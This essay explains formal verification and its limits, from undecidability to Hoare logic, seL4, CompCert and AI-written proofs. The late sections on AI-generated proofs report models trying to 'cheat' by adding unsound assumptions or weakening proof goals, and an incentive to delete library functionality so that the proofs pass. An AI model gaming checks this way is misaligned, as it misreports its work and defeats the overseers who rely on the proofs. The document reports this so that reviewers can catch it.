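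Hamlen and colleagues also corrected earlier work that had overstated what monitors can enforce. That work treated a specification as enforceable whenever a monitor could detect violations of it, but enforcement also requires preventing them. A monitor whose only power is to halt a program cannot enforce "this program never halts". A monitor may also detect a violation too late to prevent it. For example, a service might lend a resource to a program and have no way to take it back. When the program signals that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. A monitor will detect the violation if the first program uses the resource again, but by then two programs have it. To prevent this, the monitor would have to determine at the time of the signal whether the first program will ever use the resource again, and no algorithm can do that for every program.

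The best mechanism for a defender also depends on how much time and work it takes. A monitor usually slows the program down and may discover a violation halfway through a job that somebody then has to undo. A static analysis finds the problem beforehand and doesn't slow the program down. However, an always-correct check of a bounded run can take nearly as long as the run itself, so it may save no time over a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks forbidden actions. To be faster on every program, the check must sometimes answer "unknown" or make mistakes. In one of Pérez-Acle's experiments, eight gatekeepers each faced programs designed to contradict them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was right at every limit, and the seven faster ones were wrong at every limit.

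### Who can pass on a permission

Undecidability entered computer security through a question about permissions. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes an operating system's permissions as a table with a row for each process and a column for each file or process. Each cell lists rights such as "read" or "own". Users change the table through a fixed set of commands. A command checks that certain rights are present, then carries out operations that add or remove a right or create or destroy a row or column. In the paper's example, a process called Sam creates a file called Data, becomes its owner, and then gives Joe the right to read it.

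Before sharing a right, an owner would like to know whether it could reach someone who should not have it. The owner first removes trusted users from the table, since they could pass the right on but won't. Harrison and colleagues asked whether any sequence of commands can then put a given right into a cell that did not contain it. They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every table and every set of commands.

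The proof makes the table simulate a Turing machine. Each cell of the machine's tape becomes a row, and each row owns the next, which keeps them in order. Each row holds a right to itself that represents the symbol in its cell, and the row at the machine's current position holds another right that represents the machine's state. For each possible move, a command replaces the old symbol and state with the new ones, and when the machine runs out of tape, a command creates another row. The right that represents the machine's final state appears in the table exactly when the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether this will happen. One well-chosen set of commands is enough, because a universal Turing machine can simulate all the others.

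Whether a right can spread becomes decidable if each command may perform only one operation. If the right can spread at all, it can do so within a number of commands that depends on the size of the table, so an algorithm can try every sequence up to that length. Tripunitara and Li later found, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, that the proof had wrongly ignored commands that delete rights, and they repaired it. The undecidability result for unrestricted commands was unaffected. But the one-operation limit is too severe for a real system, because even creating a file takes two operations, one for the file and one to record its owner. The question is also decidable if commands may perform several operations but cannot create rows or columns, though Harrison and colleagues expected deciding it to take exponential time.

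A better restriction appeared in the same year. O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a textbook on computer security, credits Jones, Lipton and Snyder with a system whose security an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size. In their take-grant model, users can take rights from others, grant their own rights, create objects and remove rights. Security can therefore be decidable even when users can create objects, if the designer chooses the other rules carefully.

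Harrison and colleagues did not think their theorem should discourage people trying to verify operating systems. Those people would only have to consider restricted or individual cases, and "undoubtedly they have realized this already". The paper compared the problem with one from programming languages. A grammar is ambiguous if it allows two readings of the same text, and no algorithm can detect this for every grammar. But the standard LR(k) test proves many grammars unambiguous and is inconclusive for the rest, and most programming languages have a grammar that passes. The test is a sound but incomplete checker, and language designers lose little by using only grammars that pass it. Harrison and colleagues had hoped to find an equally useful test for permissions, but admitted that they had not found one.

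### How much a sound checker leaves out

Every sound checker omits at least one safe program, the self-referring program q from the previous section. Because q is only slightly longer than the checker, Pérez-Acle concludes that every sound checker of n bits omits a safe program of about n bits. A defender could add q to the checker as a special case, but the new, slightly longer checker would omit a new q of its own. Every sound checker in fact omits infinitely many safe programs. If it omitted only finitely many, someone could add them all by hand and obtain a method that confirms every safe program, which cannot exist.

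The theorem doesn't show how many useful programs a checker rejects. Sound methods settled safety for nearly all of Pérez-Acle's short programs, but they settled confidentiality in only 42.6% of the cases where the right answer was known.

Pérez-Acle also measured the losses on machines with only a few possible states. An exact test exists for these machines, because one that returns to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. Of the 2,744 machines with three states, 1,850 never open the safe. The simplest safety test accepts a machine only if it contains no instruction to open the safe. This test accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. The share accepted by a similar test for confidentiality, which accepts only machines that never publish anything, fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These losses come from using a very crude test, not from undecidability,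 and on these figures they grow quickly even for tiny machines.

Real computers also have a finite number of states, but checking a finite-state program exactly can take too many steps to be practical. After Heartbleed, the computer scientist Michael Hicks wrote that anyone who analyses programs in an ordinary programming language is stuck with either unsoundness or incompleteness. Dijkstra's Cry's blog post *Analysis Tools and Michael Hicks* (2016) correctly replied that engineers may choose to model a program as a finite-state machine, to which Rice's theorem does not apply. However, a program with m bits of memory can be in 2^m states, and Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about such programs needs on the order of 2^m steps for some of them. With just 100 bits of memory, that is about 10^30 steps, so in practice a checker for finite-state programs must also sometimes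 answer "unknown".

### Treating obscure code as faulty

One way to live with such a checker is to treat code that is hard to verify as faulty, even if it is correct. iabervon (2006), in *Limitations and Evolution*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, argued that Rice's theorem is a problem only for people who accept correct programs that nobody can practically show to be correct. iabervon considered code faulty if verifying it takes substantial analysis, because the next person to change it will probably break it. Good code should "not just be correct, but obviously correct", so a checker may reasonably give up after a limited effort. By this standard, Program 3 was faulty until the programmer added the test. iabervon allowed for exceptions. A compiler has to translate strange code as faithfully as sensible code, and someone who has agreed to run every harmless program can't reject one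 for being obscure.

Another reader, nix, objected that static checkers often have to give up on perfectly ordinary code. This is a serious objection because working programmers will soon abandon a rule that rejects too much useful code. iabervon agreed that a checker is useful only if it seldom fails on code that people can see is right, but didn't think Rice's theorem was mainly responsible for the failures. Checkers often fail because they don't support the kinds of reasons that programmers rely on. Even a decidable question, such as whether there is a proof that fits on one page, can take far too long to answer by search. But the programmer usually had the reason in mind before writing the code, and may have explained it in a comment. iabervon proposed that programmers write such reasons as annotations that a checker can read, so that it only has to confirm them.

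## Writing a program together with its proof

In 1949, Alan Turing proposed something like iabervon's annotations. His example, as Thomas recounted in *Making Software 'Correct by Construction'* (2017), was the sum of five four-digit numbers. Someone who has the carry digits as well as the answer can check each column separately. Turing proposed checking long programs the same way. The programmer attaches claims to points in the program, and each claim should be true whenever execution reaches that point. A reader then checks one short stretch of code at a time. Turing also saw that loops need a separate argument to show that they end.

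The idea lay unused for about twenty years, until Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare turned it into a system of rules, now known as Floyd–Hoare logic. Its basic statement is the *Hoare triple*

{P} C {Q},

which means that if P is true before the command C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. For an assignment, one finds P by putting the new value into Q. For example, i ≤ n is true after "i = i + 1" if i + 1 ≤ n was true before it. For two commands in a row, the condition that the first one establishes has to be the one that the second one needs. The rule for loops is:

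if {I and b} C {I}, then {I} while b: C {I and not b}.

The statement I is the loop's invariant. If it is true at the start and each pass through the loop keeps it true, it is still true when the loop ends, however many passes that takes. A triple does not guarantee that the loop ends. To prove that it does, the programmer finds a whole-number quantity that never drops below zero and gets smaller on every pass.

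### Copying a message into a buffer

Suppose a server copies incoming messages into a 256-byte buffer with positions 0 to 255. The sender states the length of each message, n, as a 16-bit number, so n can be anything from 0 to 65,535. Let r be the number of bytes that actually arrived.

The work starts with the specification. If n is at most 256 and at most r, the routine must copy the first n bytes of the message into the first n positions of the buffer and return "accepted". Otherwise it must leave the buffer unchanged and return "refused". It must always finish and never read outside the message or write outside the buffer. It may assume that the message and the buffer occupy separate memory.

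Next, the programmer chooses a structure that suits a proof. Copying one byte at a time from the front is a good choice, because a single sentence describes the situation at any moment: the first i positions of the buffer match the message. Here is a first attempt, in which i is a 16-bit number:

```
copy(msg, r, n):
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        buf[i] = msg[i]
        i = i + 1
    return "accepted"
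```

The programmer then states the invariant that, at the top of the loop, 0 ≤ i ≤ n and buf[k] = msg[k] for every k from 0 to i − 1.

A tool can use the code, the specification and the invariant to generate a list of *proof obligations*, which are the statements that have to be true for the program to be correct. For the write to buf[i], the programmer has to show that i is at most 255, given that 0 ≤ i ≤ n and i < n. This doesn't follow, since i could be 256 and n could be 257. The failed obligation exposes a real flaw. A sender who states a length of 65,535 can make the server write 65,279 bytes past the end of the buffer, and if the server stores the address of its next instruction there, the sender may be able to choose what the server runs next.

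When an obligation fails, the programmer can change the program. Here the repair is a guard before the loop, "if n > 256: return 'refused'", and the obligation about writing now holds. But the obligation about reading msg[i] requires i < r, and that still fails. A sender can state a length of 200 and send only 10 bytes. The routine would then fill the buffer with 190 bytes of whatever lay in memory after the message, and if the server later sent the buffer back, the sender would receive them. Heartbleed worked like this. A programmer who was worried only about overflowing the buffer might well have stopped after the first guard, but the tool generates an obligation for every read as well as every write. The finished routine has both guards:

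```
copy(msg, r, n):
    if n > 256 or n > r: return "refused"
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        buf[i] = msg[i]
        i = i + 1
    return "accepted"
```

Every obligation now has a short proof:

| Obligation | Reason |
|---|---|
| The invariant is true when the loop begins. | i is 0 and n is not negative, so 0 ≤ i ≤ n. No positions come before 0, so nothing has to match yet. |
| msg[i] is inside the message. | The loop body runs only if i < n, and the guard ensures n ≤ r, so i < r. |
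| buf[i] is inside the buffer. | i < n and n ≤ 256, so i is at most 255. |
| i + 1 fits into 16 bits. | i < n, so i + 1 ≤ n ≤ 256. |
| One pass keeps the invariant true. | Since i < n, the new value i + 1 is at most n. The first i positions already matched, and the pass makes position i match without changing the others or the message. |
| The loop ends. | n − i is a whole number, the invariant keeps it from dropping below 0, and each pass reduces it by 1. |
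| An accepted message is in the buffer. | The loop ends only when i ≥ n. The invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n, and the first n positions match. |
| A refusal is correct. | The routine refuses exactly when n > 256 or n > r, and it does so before it writes anything. |

A programmer who knows that positions only go up to 255 might store i in 8 bits. When n is 256, i would then go from 255 back to 0, and the loop would never end. The fourth obligation fails for that version, because 256 doesn't fit into 8 bits.

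These eight arguments cover every message, including about 10^616 different ones of full length. Tests can miss faults even in very short programs. Klein, in *Correct OS kernel?*, describes a program that divides x by y if x is less than y, and otherwise divides y by x. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every line, but the program still divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. A proof would have required the programmer to show that the divisor is not zero in each division.

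Automatic provers can usually handle arithmetic this simple. Thomas describes iFACTS, a system that British air traffic controllers use. It has 529,000 lines of code and over 150,000 proof obligations, almost 99% of which a tool proves without help. A full run took about three hours, but reusing stored proofs cut this to 15 minutes, so programmers soon find out whether a change has broken anything. The proof mainly shows that the program can't fail with errors such as overflows, not that it always calculates the right answer.

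### Letting the proof suggest the code

The first version of the copy routine was wrong and was repaired with the help of the proof. Edsger Dijkstra wanted programmers to start with the proof and derive the code from it. He used the *weakest precondition*, the least demanding condition that, if true before a command runs, guarantees that the command finishes and leaves a chosen statement true.

For the copy routine, the goal is that the first n positions match. Replacing n with a variable i gives the weaker statement that the first i positions match. This is trivially true when i is 0 and is the goal itself when i is n, so the program should start with i = 0 and increase i until it equals n. The weakest precondition for "i = i + 1" to leave the first i positions matching is that the first i + 1 positions match beforehand. The first i already do, so the missing command is the one that copies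 byte i. That command is safe only if i is less than both r and 256, and the simplest way to guarantee this for every i below n is to check n against both limits before the loop. The derivation therefore produces both guards without anyone having to discover an attack first.

Programmers can't derive a large system all at once, so they work by *refinement*. They start with an abstract description and replace it with more detailed ones until they reach code. One description refines another if it can do only what the other allows. If the code refines the design and the design refines the specification, then the code refines the specification, so programmers can prove each step separately.

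Another option is to use a language in which every accepted program terminates, so that the halting problem does not arise for those programs. The language of the Coq proof checker is one. A function in Coq may call itself only on a smaller part of its input, unless the programmer supplies some other proof that the calls end. Every such language leaves out some programs that do terminate, including its own interpreter. Suppose the language contained a program U(p, x) that gave the output of any program p on input x. It would then also contain D(p) = U(p, p) + 1, and running D on its own text would produce a number one greater than itself, which is impossible. This limit is rarely a problem for a defender. A server has to run forever, but it can do so with a single outer loop around routines that each finish.

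### Why Rice's theorem does not stand in the way

The programmer who wrote the copy routine never had to judge arbitrary programs, which is the task Rice's theorem rules out. When the first version failed, the programmer wrote another.

Checking a finished proof is decidable, so an algorithm can in principle find a program and its proof together. It goes through all pairs of texts in order of combined length, treats the first text in each pair as a program and the second as a proof, and runs the proof checker. It stops at the first pair in which the proof shows that the program meets the specification. Only finitely many pairs come before any given pair, and each check finishes, so the search succeeds whenever there is a program that provably meets the specification.

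This search works for any formal specification, including those that Rice's theorem covers. It doesn't contradict the theorem because it never has to decide whether a program without a proof is correct. It skips many correct programs, and it runs forever if no program provably meets the specification.

Nobody would run such a search in practice. If the copy routine and its proof took 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 64, there would be about 10^1806 texts of that length to try. People do far better because they usually know why their program ought to work. AI systems can now often find the proofs as well.

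People can't solve the halting problem in general any more than static analysis tools can. For example, no one knows whether a program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, and stops when it finds one, will ever halt. Klein overstates the contrast between automatic and human proof when he writes that people building a proof, unlike static analysis tools, "have no problem solving the halting problem". His team proved that every call terminates in one particular kernel, which they had designed themselves.

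### Tokeneer

In 2002, suppliers were telling the US National Security Agency (NSA) that the higher levels of security certification were too difficult and expensive. The NSA asked Praxis, a British company that called its method "correctness by construction", to rebuild part of the Tokeneer system. The software reads a visitor's security pass and fingerprint and decides whether to unlock the door to a secure room.

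The team wrote a specification of about 100 pages in Z, a notation based on logic and set theory, and then refined it into a more detailed design. Where the specification allowed several actions at once, for example, the design settled which came first. They wrote the core in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada with annotations that tools can check. Barnes, Chapman and colleagues (2006) report in *Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* that the core came to 9,939 lines and that the whole project took 260 person-days, with 29% of that time spent on coding and proof. Independent testers simulated a year of use in a couple of weeks. They counted only two failures against the project, both omissions from the user manual.

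The software still had defects. AdaCore's *Tokeneer* page lists four discovered since delivery, and Barnes, in *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods*, counted five. Machine-checked proof had covered only part of the work. Thomas notes that the team proved the step from specification to design only for the less obvious operations, and a written note justified one of the invariants for the log files. AdaCore, which makes the SPARK tools, later returned to the code with a newer version of them, which at first could not prove 234 checks. AdaCore's *Tokeneer Fully Verified with SPARK 2014* (2018) reports that a few changes reduced these to 39, which people justified by hand, and that the tools now check the log invariant too. AdaCore also planted four vulnerabilities in the code: an information leak, a back door, a buffer overflow and an implementation flaw. The tools detected all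 four, but AdaCore had chosen them itself as a demonstration.

Tokeneer is best known for its low development cost. The team produced 38 lines a day over the whole project, but *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* objects that repetitive code inflates this figure. For instance, a programmer would have to edit the name of the log file in 17 places to change it. A second experiment is better evidence that ordinary programmers can learn the method. The NSA gave three students 12 weeks to add a keypad and a password to the system. None of them had used Z before and only one had seen SPARK, but according to Thomas they updated the specification, design, code and proofs, and nobody found a defect in their work.

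### The seL4 kernel

The proof of seL4 goes further by showing that the code does exactly what its specification describes. A kernel has full control of the machine, so a single bug in it can undo every other protection. seL4 is a *microkernel*, so it leaves files, networking and device drivers to ordinary programs outside it. *Proof Statistics*, from Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the kernel's size in 2009 as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and was 200,000 lines long.

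The designers structured the kernel to make it easier to verify. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) that most kernel calls first check their arguments without changing anything, and then carry out an operation that cannot fail. This avoids having to prove that the kernel can undo a half-finished operation. The kernel also runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for them only at a few chosen points, because code that can be interrupted at any moment is much harder to reason about.

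The proof has two refinement steps, the first from an abstract specification to a detailed one and the second from there to the C code. The first step took eight person-years, and 80% of that work went into invariants. Many of these concern lists, such as the requirement that each backward link points to the right element, and the team had to show that no kernel operation breaks them. Some invariants also simplified the code. One let the team replace about 20 lines of a planned optimisation with one.

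When proof obligations failed, the team changed the specifications as well as the code. The first step led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half to fix bugs and the rest to make the proof easier. Student projects and other early uses had exposed 16 bugs in the C code before the second step began, and the proof then exposed another 144. Most were slips such as typing errors, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. For example, one check compared a value from the interrupt hardware with 0, although the hardware uses 255 to signal that no interrupt is waiting.

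Building the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, nine of which went into tools that others can reuse. Klein and colleagues put the total cost at $362 per line. That is less than a fiftieth of the $20,000 that Cowan estimated in 2006, although Cowan expected long programs to cost more per line than short ones. Re-proving the kernel took about a week after one small system call was added, but one and a half to two person-years after a large set of features was added.

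The team later built on this result to prove *integrity*, which means that no program can change data without permission, and *confidentiality*, which means that no program can read data without permission. By 2014 a further proof connected the C code to the machine code, so the result no longer depended on the compiler. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code. People have found defects in the unverified parts in that time, including in the code that starts the kernel.

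### The CompCert compiler

Most proofs about programs concern the source code, and a faulty compiler can turn correct source code into faulty machine code. CompCert is a compiler for a large part of C, and its developers wrote most of it in Coq's language and proved it correct there. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, states the property that a verified compiler should have. If the compiler turns a source program S into machine code C without reporting an error, then

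if S is safe, every behaviour of C is also a behaviour of S.

A program is *safe* here if it never does something undefined, such as reading outside an array. The theorem gives no guarantee about the first version of the copy routine, which could write outside its buffer. The finished version is safe, so everything proved about it also holds for the machine code.

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same way, so, as Leroy notes, a tool that compares source and machine code must sometimes fail to recognise a correct translation. The compiler avoids this problem because it only has to translate a program correctly, not judge arbitrary machine code. Leroy adds that a compiler that reported an error for every program would count as verified, so developers have to test separately whether their compiler accepts useful programs.

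*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the original development at 42,000 lines of Coq and three person-years. By 2011, it had grown to 50,000 lines and four person-years (Leroy, *Verifying a compiler*, 2011).

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), from the University of Utah, reports an unusually good test of the proof's practical value. The researchers used Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled versions. If one compiler disagreed with the rest, it was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One widely used version of the compiler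 GCC, for instance, compiled a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255.

CompCert had bugs too, but in places the proof did not cover. Six were in an unverified early stage that prepares the source code. Two produced instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor's instructions had left out that limit. Testing found none in the optimising stages, where the other compilers had many of their bugs. Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time, and by early 2011 its development version was the only compiler for which Csmith could not find wrong code. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, so it has fewer opportunities for mistakes, but that alone would not explain why all of its wrong-code bugs were outside the verified part.

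### Does a proof of function exclude injected code?

The proof that the adding service never returns zero also ruled out code injection, because injected code could have made the service return zero. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* generalizes this argument. Suppose the specification forbids some behaviour that a piece of code could produce. If some input let attackers run code of their choice inside the program, they could produce that behaviour and break the specification. A proof that the program meets its specification on every input therefore shows that no such input exists. Klein drew the same conclusion for seL4 in 2009.

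A proof that the adding service always returns correct sums can also rule out attacks that leave the sums correct. Suppose an attacker could use the service's computer to send spam while the service went on returning correct sums. This would not violate the specification, but the same vulnerability would let another attacker make the service return zero instead of the correct sum. The proof shows that nobody can do that, so the vulnerability does not exist. The proof does have to describe the program's memory realistically, since a proof about addition in the abstract does not cover buffers.

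The argument may not cover an attacker who can do less than run arbitrary code. The loose specification for the adding service requires only that every reply be a positive number. A service that leaked its secret key as a positive number, through a flaw like Heartbleed, could still meet this specification. So would a service that any attacker could crash, since a crashed service sends no replies. The full specification, which requires the correct sum for every request, rules out both. The essay suggests that if an attacker can overwrite some stored data, either the data did not matter or the attacker can use it to break the specification. This is true only if "matter" means "affect what the specification covers". A log of customers' names might not affect any sum, but the customers would still care who could change it.

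Some programs also have to run other people's code. seL4 runs whatever applications its users install, and its proof shows only that foreign code cannot run as part of the kernel. Attackers can still take over a badly written application, but a separate proof of integrity shows that the kernel limits what the hijacked application can do. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* gives the example of a buffer overflow in an audio driver, which may stop the sound but cannot affect the critical components of a properly configured system.

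The argument is weakest for secrets. Whenever a specification leaves a choice open, a program can use that choice to reveal something. For example, a service that may reply with any positive number could reply 1 if a secret bit is 0 and 2 if it is 1. The abstract specification of seL4 left some choices of this kind open, so a proof of confidentiality for the specification would not automatically have applied to the code. The whole integrity proof had taken seven person-months. Klein and colleagues spent about 18 removing these choices and updating the earlier proofs, almost as many as they spent on the confidentiality proofs.

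Almost no functional specification constrains running time. Consider a routine that compares a 16-byte password with the correct one, byte by byte, and stops at the first difference. It accepts the right password and rejects all others, so it meets its specification. But it takes slightly longer when more of the first bytes are right. An attacker who can measure this can find the bytes one after another, without injecting any code, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of about 3 × 10^38.

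A stricter specification can require the routine to carry out the same instructions whatever the password is, and a programmer can meet it by always comparing all 16 bytes. This is much harder for a whole kernel, partly because the hardware also affects timing. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that the confidentiality proof for seL4 covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data but not through timing. *The seL4 verification project*, a page from the same group, lists as work in progress a proof that the kernel blocks timing channels.

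## Using AI to prove existing software correct

seL4's developers designed their kernel to make the proof easier, and the proof still took about 20 person-years. The people who wrote most of the software in use today never expected anyone to prove anything about it. Between August and November 2026, several groups published proofs about such software, and AI models had written most of the proofs.

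### Which of the model's mistakes matter

Suppose a model has to supply the invariant for the copy routine and proposes i < n instead of i ≤ n. The proof then fails, because a message of length 0 starts the loop with i = 0 and n = 0. The model has to try again, but the mistake does no other harm. The same is true of a mistake in any auxiliary statement that a model invents for a proof.

The checker cannot determine whether the final theorem is the one people wanted, so people have to check that themselves. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) used agents to write about 125,000 lines of proof that nobody has to read. People focus their review on the theorems about the functions that other programs call, and on 2,827 lines of Lean that mostly restate the published standards. This review is necessary because models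 still tried to "cheat", as Ho and colleagues put it, by adding unsound assumptions or weakening the goal.

A model can also satisfy its instructions by proving a theorem that is true but useless. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 copy functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into Lean and prove at least one thing about each. Every proof was correct, but fewer than half of the functions checked in a later review passed it. One typical theorem stated that if a counting function returns a number, the number is at least zero. A function that always crashes would satisfy this theorem, and so would one that returns 0 whenever the true count is very large.

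A second agent now checks each theorem to see whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy it. In one file of 142 functions, this reviewer accepted none in the first round and 135 by the fifth. By November it had accepted 4,071 functions. The work had also produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that ordinary Python code could use to crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The reviewer's approval is still only a model's judgement, and the proofs are about the Lean copies, which agents compare with real Python by testing.

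### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, wanted to verify 123 open-source libraries that had fuzz tests but no formal specifications. Fuzzing means running a program on enormous numbers of partly random inputs and watching for crashes. For each test, a developer writes a short piece of code, called a harness, that passes the input to the library. A harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and report an error if the output differs from the original input. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such tests continuously for open-source projects.

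A harness already contains a specification of sorts, namely that it should never fail. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how Anthropic and Theorem turned this into a theorem:

1. They compiled the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a fairly simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, the compiler added checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access, where it might otherwise have carried on unnoticed.
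2. A tool combined the machine code with formal descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program, and generated the statement to prove. It says that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed check, whatever memory layout it gets and however the modelled operating system responds.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, the current name of Coq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

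The theorem covers every possible input below 64 MB, whereas a fuzzer might try billions of them. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits.

A program that ends normally must halt, so each of these theorems answers a halting question about one program and every input up to the limit. Claude proved 239 of them, one for each harness. The limits on input and memory simplify the question in principle. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the model of the computer gives each program a fixed memory budget, so the program has only finitely many possible states. But there are far too many states to check one by one, so Claude had to work out why the loops end and the reads stay inside their buffers.

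The proofs came to about 180 million lines and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts a typical proof at 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. seL4's proof had about 27 lines for each line of C, so the new proofs are long mainly because they cover so much machine code. However, the seL4 proof establishes exactly what the kernel does, while most of the new theorems only exclude crashes and memory errors. Lim and colleagues also list the cost of tokens, the units of text that a model is billed for, among the things that must come down before such proofs can become routine.

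When a proof failed because the library had a bug, Claude patched the library, the tool generated a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proved that statement instead. This gave Claude an incentive to cheat by removing functionality, since a library that does nothing never crashes. To discourage this, the scoring penalised patches and gave credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and the team logged and audited every change.

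Claude found hundreds of bugs in this way, including some that fuzzing would rarely reach because they need an input of tens of megabytes. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to repair a library, the theorem holds only for the repaired version, not for the copies people had already installed. Other targets needed no changes, even though their programmers had not been trying to write provable code, and Anthropic has published proofs for these.

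### A proof about one way of using a library

A harness usually calls the library's functions in a fixed order. This is enough for a fuzzer, but Lim and colleagues argue that it makes the harness a poor specification. Their example is a small library with functions to open, read and close a data stream. The read function should shorten any request for more bytes than remain, but it mistakenly compares the request with the length of the whole stream.

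The mistake doesn't affect the first read, because the whole stream still remains. The harness opens a stream, reads once and closes it, so the proof that the harness never fails is correct. Suppose another program, using the library exactly as intended, reads 40 bytes from a 64-byte stream and then asks for 40 more. Only 24 remain, but 40 is less than 64, so the function copies all 40 bytes and runs 16 bytes past the end.

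For 29 of the libraries, Lim and colleagues measured what percentage of the functions each library offers are called by its harness. The average was 22.1%, with 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, a parser for the JSON data format. These percentages understate how much code the proofs cover, because a single call to a parser can run most of a library's internal code. But a function counts as covered even if the harness calls it only once and in one way, like the read function in the example.

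Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions such as "open", "read 40 bytes" and "close". It carries them out in order and skips any that would misuse the library, such as reading from a closed stream, since a crash would then be the caller's fault. Every legal sequence of calls corresponds to some input, so a proof that no input causes an error would cover every program that uses the library properly. For the small library, the proof would need the invariant that the current position is never past the end of the stream. The faulty read function breaks this invariant.

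AI agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries from the code and documentation, and people reviewed them. On average, the harnesses call 89.3% of the functions. Using them as ordinary fuzz tests has already exposed new bugs. Lim and colleagues have not proved the stronger theorems, which they released as challenges for others. These proofs will be harder because they must cover sequences of calls of any length and all the state the library keeps between calls.

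OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic, were too big for this approach. Each offers more than 2,000 functions, and people could not have properly reviewed a harness for that many. For libraries of this size, writing down what to prove may become harder than proving it.

### Comparing code with a published standard

Cryptographic software often already has a detailed specification, published by a standards body. Microsoft is gradually moving SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows, from C to Rust, a language whose memory rules prevent many common errors. Ho and colleagues verified 16,680 lines of Rust for SymCrypt. Some was already in use, and the rest was experimental code that they had mostly written themselves.

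They restated each standard in Lean, line by line where possible, so that a reviewer can compare the two side by side. Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, translate the Rust code into Lean. Agents then prove that the translated code always gives the result that the standard prescribes and never aborts with an error. This is a much stronger theorem than the absence of crashes, because it also rules out a function that runs without crashing but returns the wrong ciphertext.

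One of the bugs they found was in FrodoKEM, a key exchange scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. One of its functions should return 255 if two lists of numbers are equal and 0 if they are not. It combines all the differences into a 16-bit number, which is 0 only for equal lists. It then subtracts 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, shifts the result to the right and keeps the last 8 bits. Equal lists correctly give 255, because subtracting 1 from 0 wraps around to 32 ones. For unequal lists, a shift of 16 places would always give 0, but the code shifted by only 8, so a combined difference of 65,535 also gave 255 and the function reported the lists as equal. With this bug, the scheme could return a value that depended on a secret even though a check had failed.

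The agents found another bug in code that SymCrypt already used for the hash function SHA-3. A caller can request the output in several pieces, and if a piece started in the middle of an 8-byte block, the code overwrote bytes it had just produced. The proof failed in exactly this case, and the agent drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. (SymCrypt's developers found the same bug independently by testing.)

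Ho and colleagues also had to prove that a loop with no obvious limit always stops. The loop is part of ML-KEM, the main standard for key exchange that is expected to withstand quantum computers, and it fills an array with 256 random-looking numbers below 3,329. It reads the output of a function called SHAKE128 three bytes at a time, gets two candidates from them and discards any that are too large. Every candidate could conceivably be too large from some point on, in which case the loop might never fill the array and stop.

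Barbosa and Schwabe showed mathematically that this cannot happen. SHAKE128 produces its output by repeatedly scrambling a state of 1,600 bits, and the scrambling never turns two different states into the same one. Since there are only finitely many states, repeated scrambling must eventually lead back to the starting state. The output then includes bytes from that state, among them 43 groups of three zero bytes. Each group gives two zeros, which are acceptable because they are below 3,329. Every return therefore adds at least 86 acceptable numbers, and the array is full after at most three returns. The returns are extremely far apart, and in practice the array fills up long before the first one. An agent turned the argument into a 1,400-line Lean proof in less than an hour.

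### What the proofs cost

Ho and colleagues estimate that an agent's proof costs a few dollars per line of Rust, compared with $362 per line for building and proving seL4. Their estimate excludes the cost of writing and reviewing the specifications and building the tools, which include a supporting library of 29,000 lines of Lean. Verification also became much faster during the project. Early on, the team needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent could specify, write and verify another algorithm in about a week, followed by a few days of human review.

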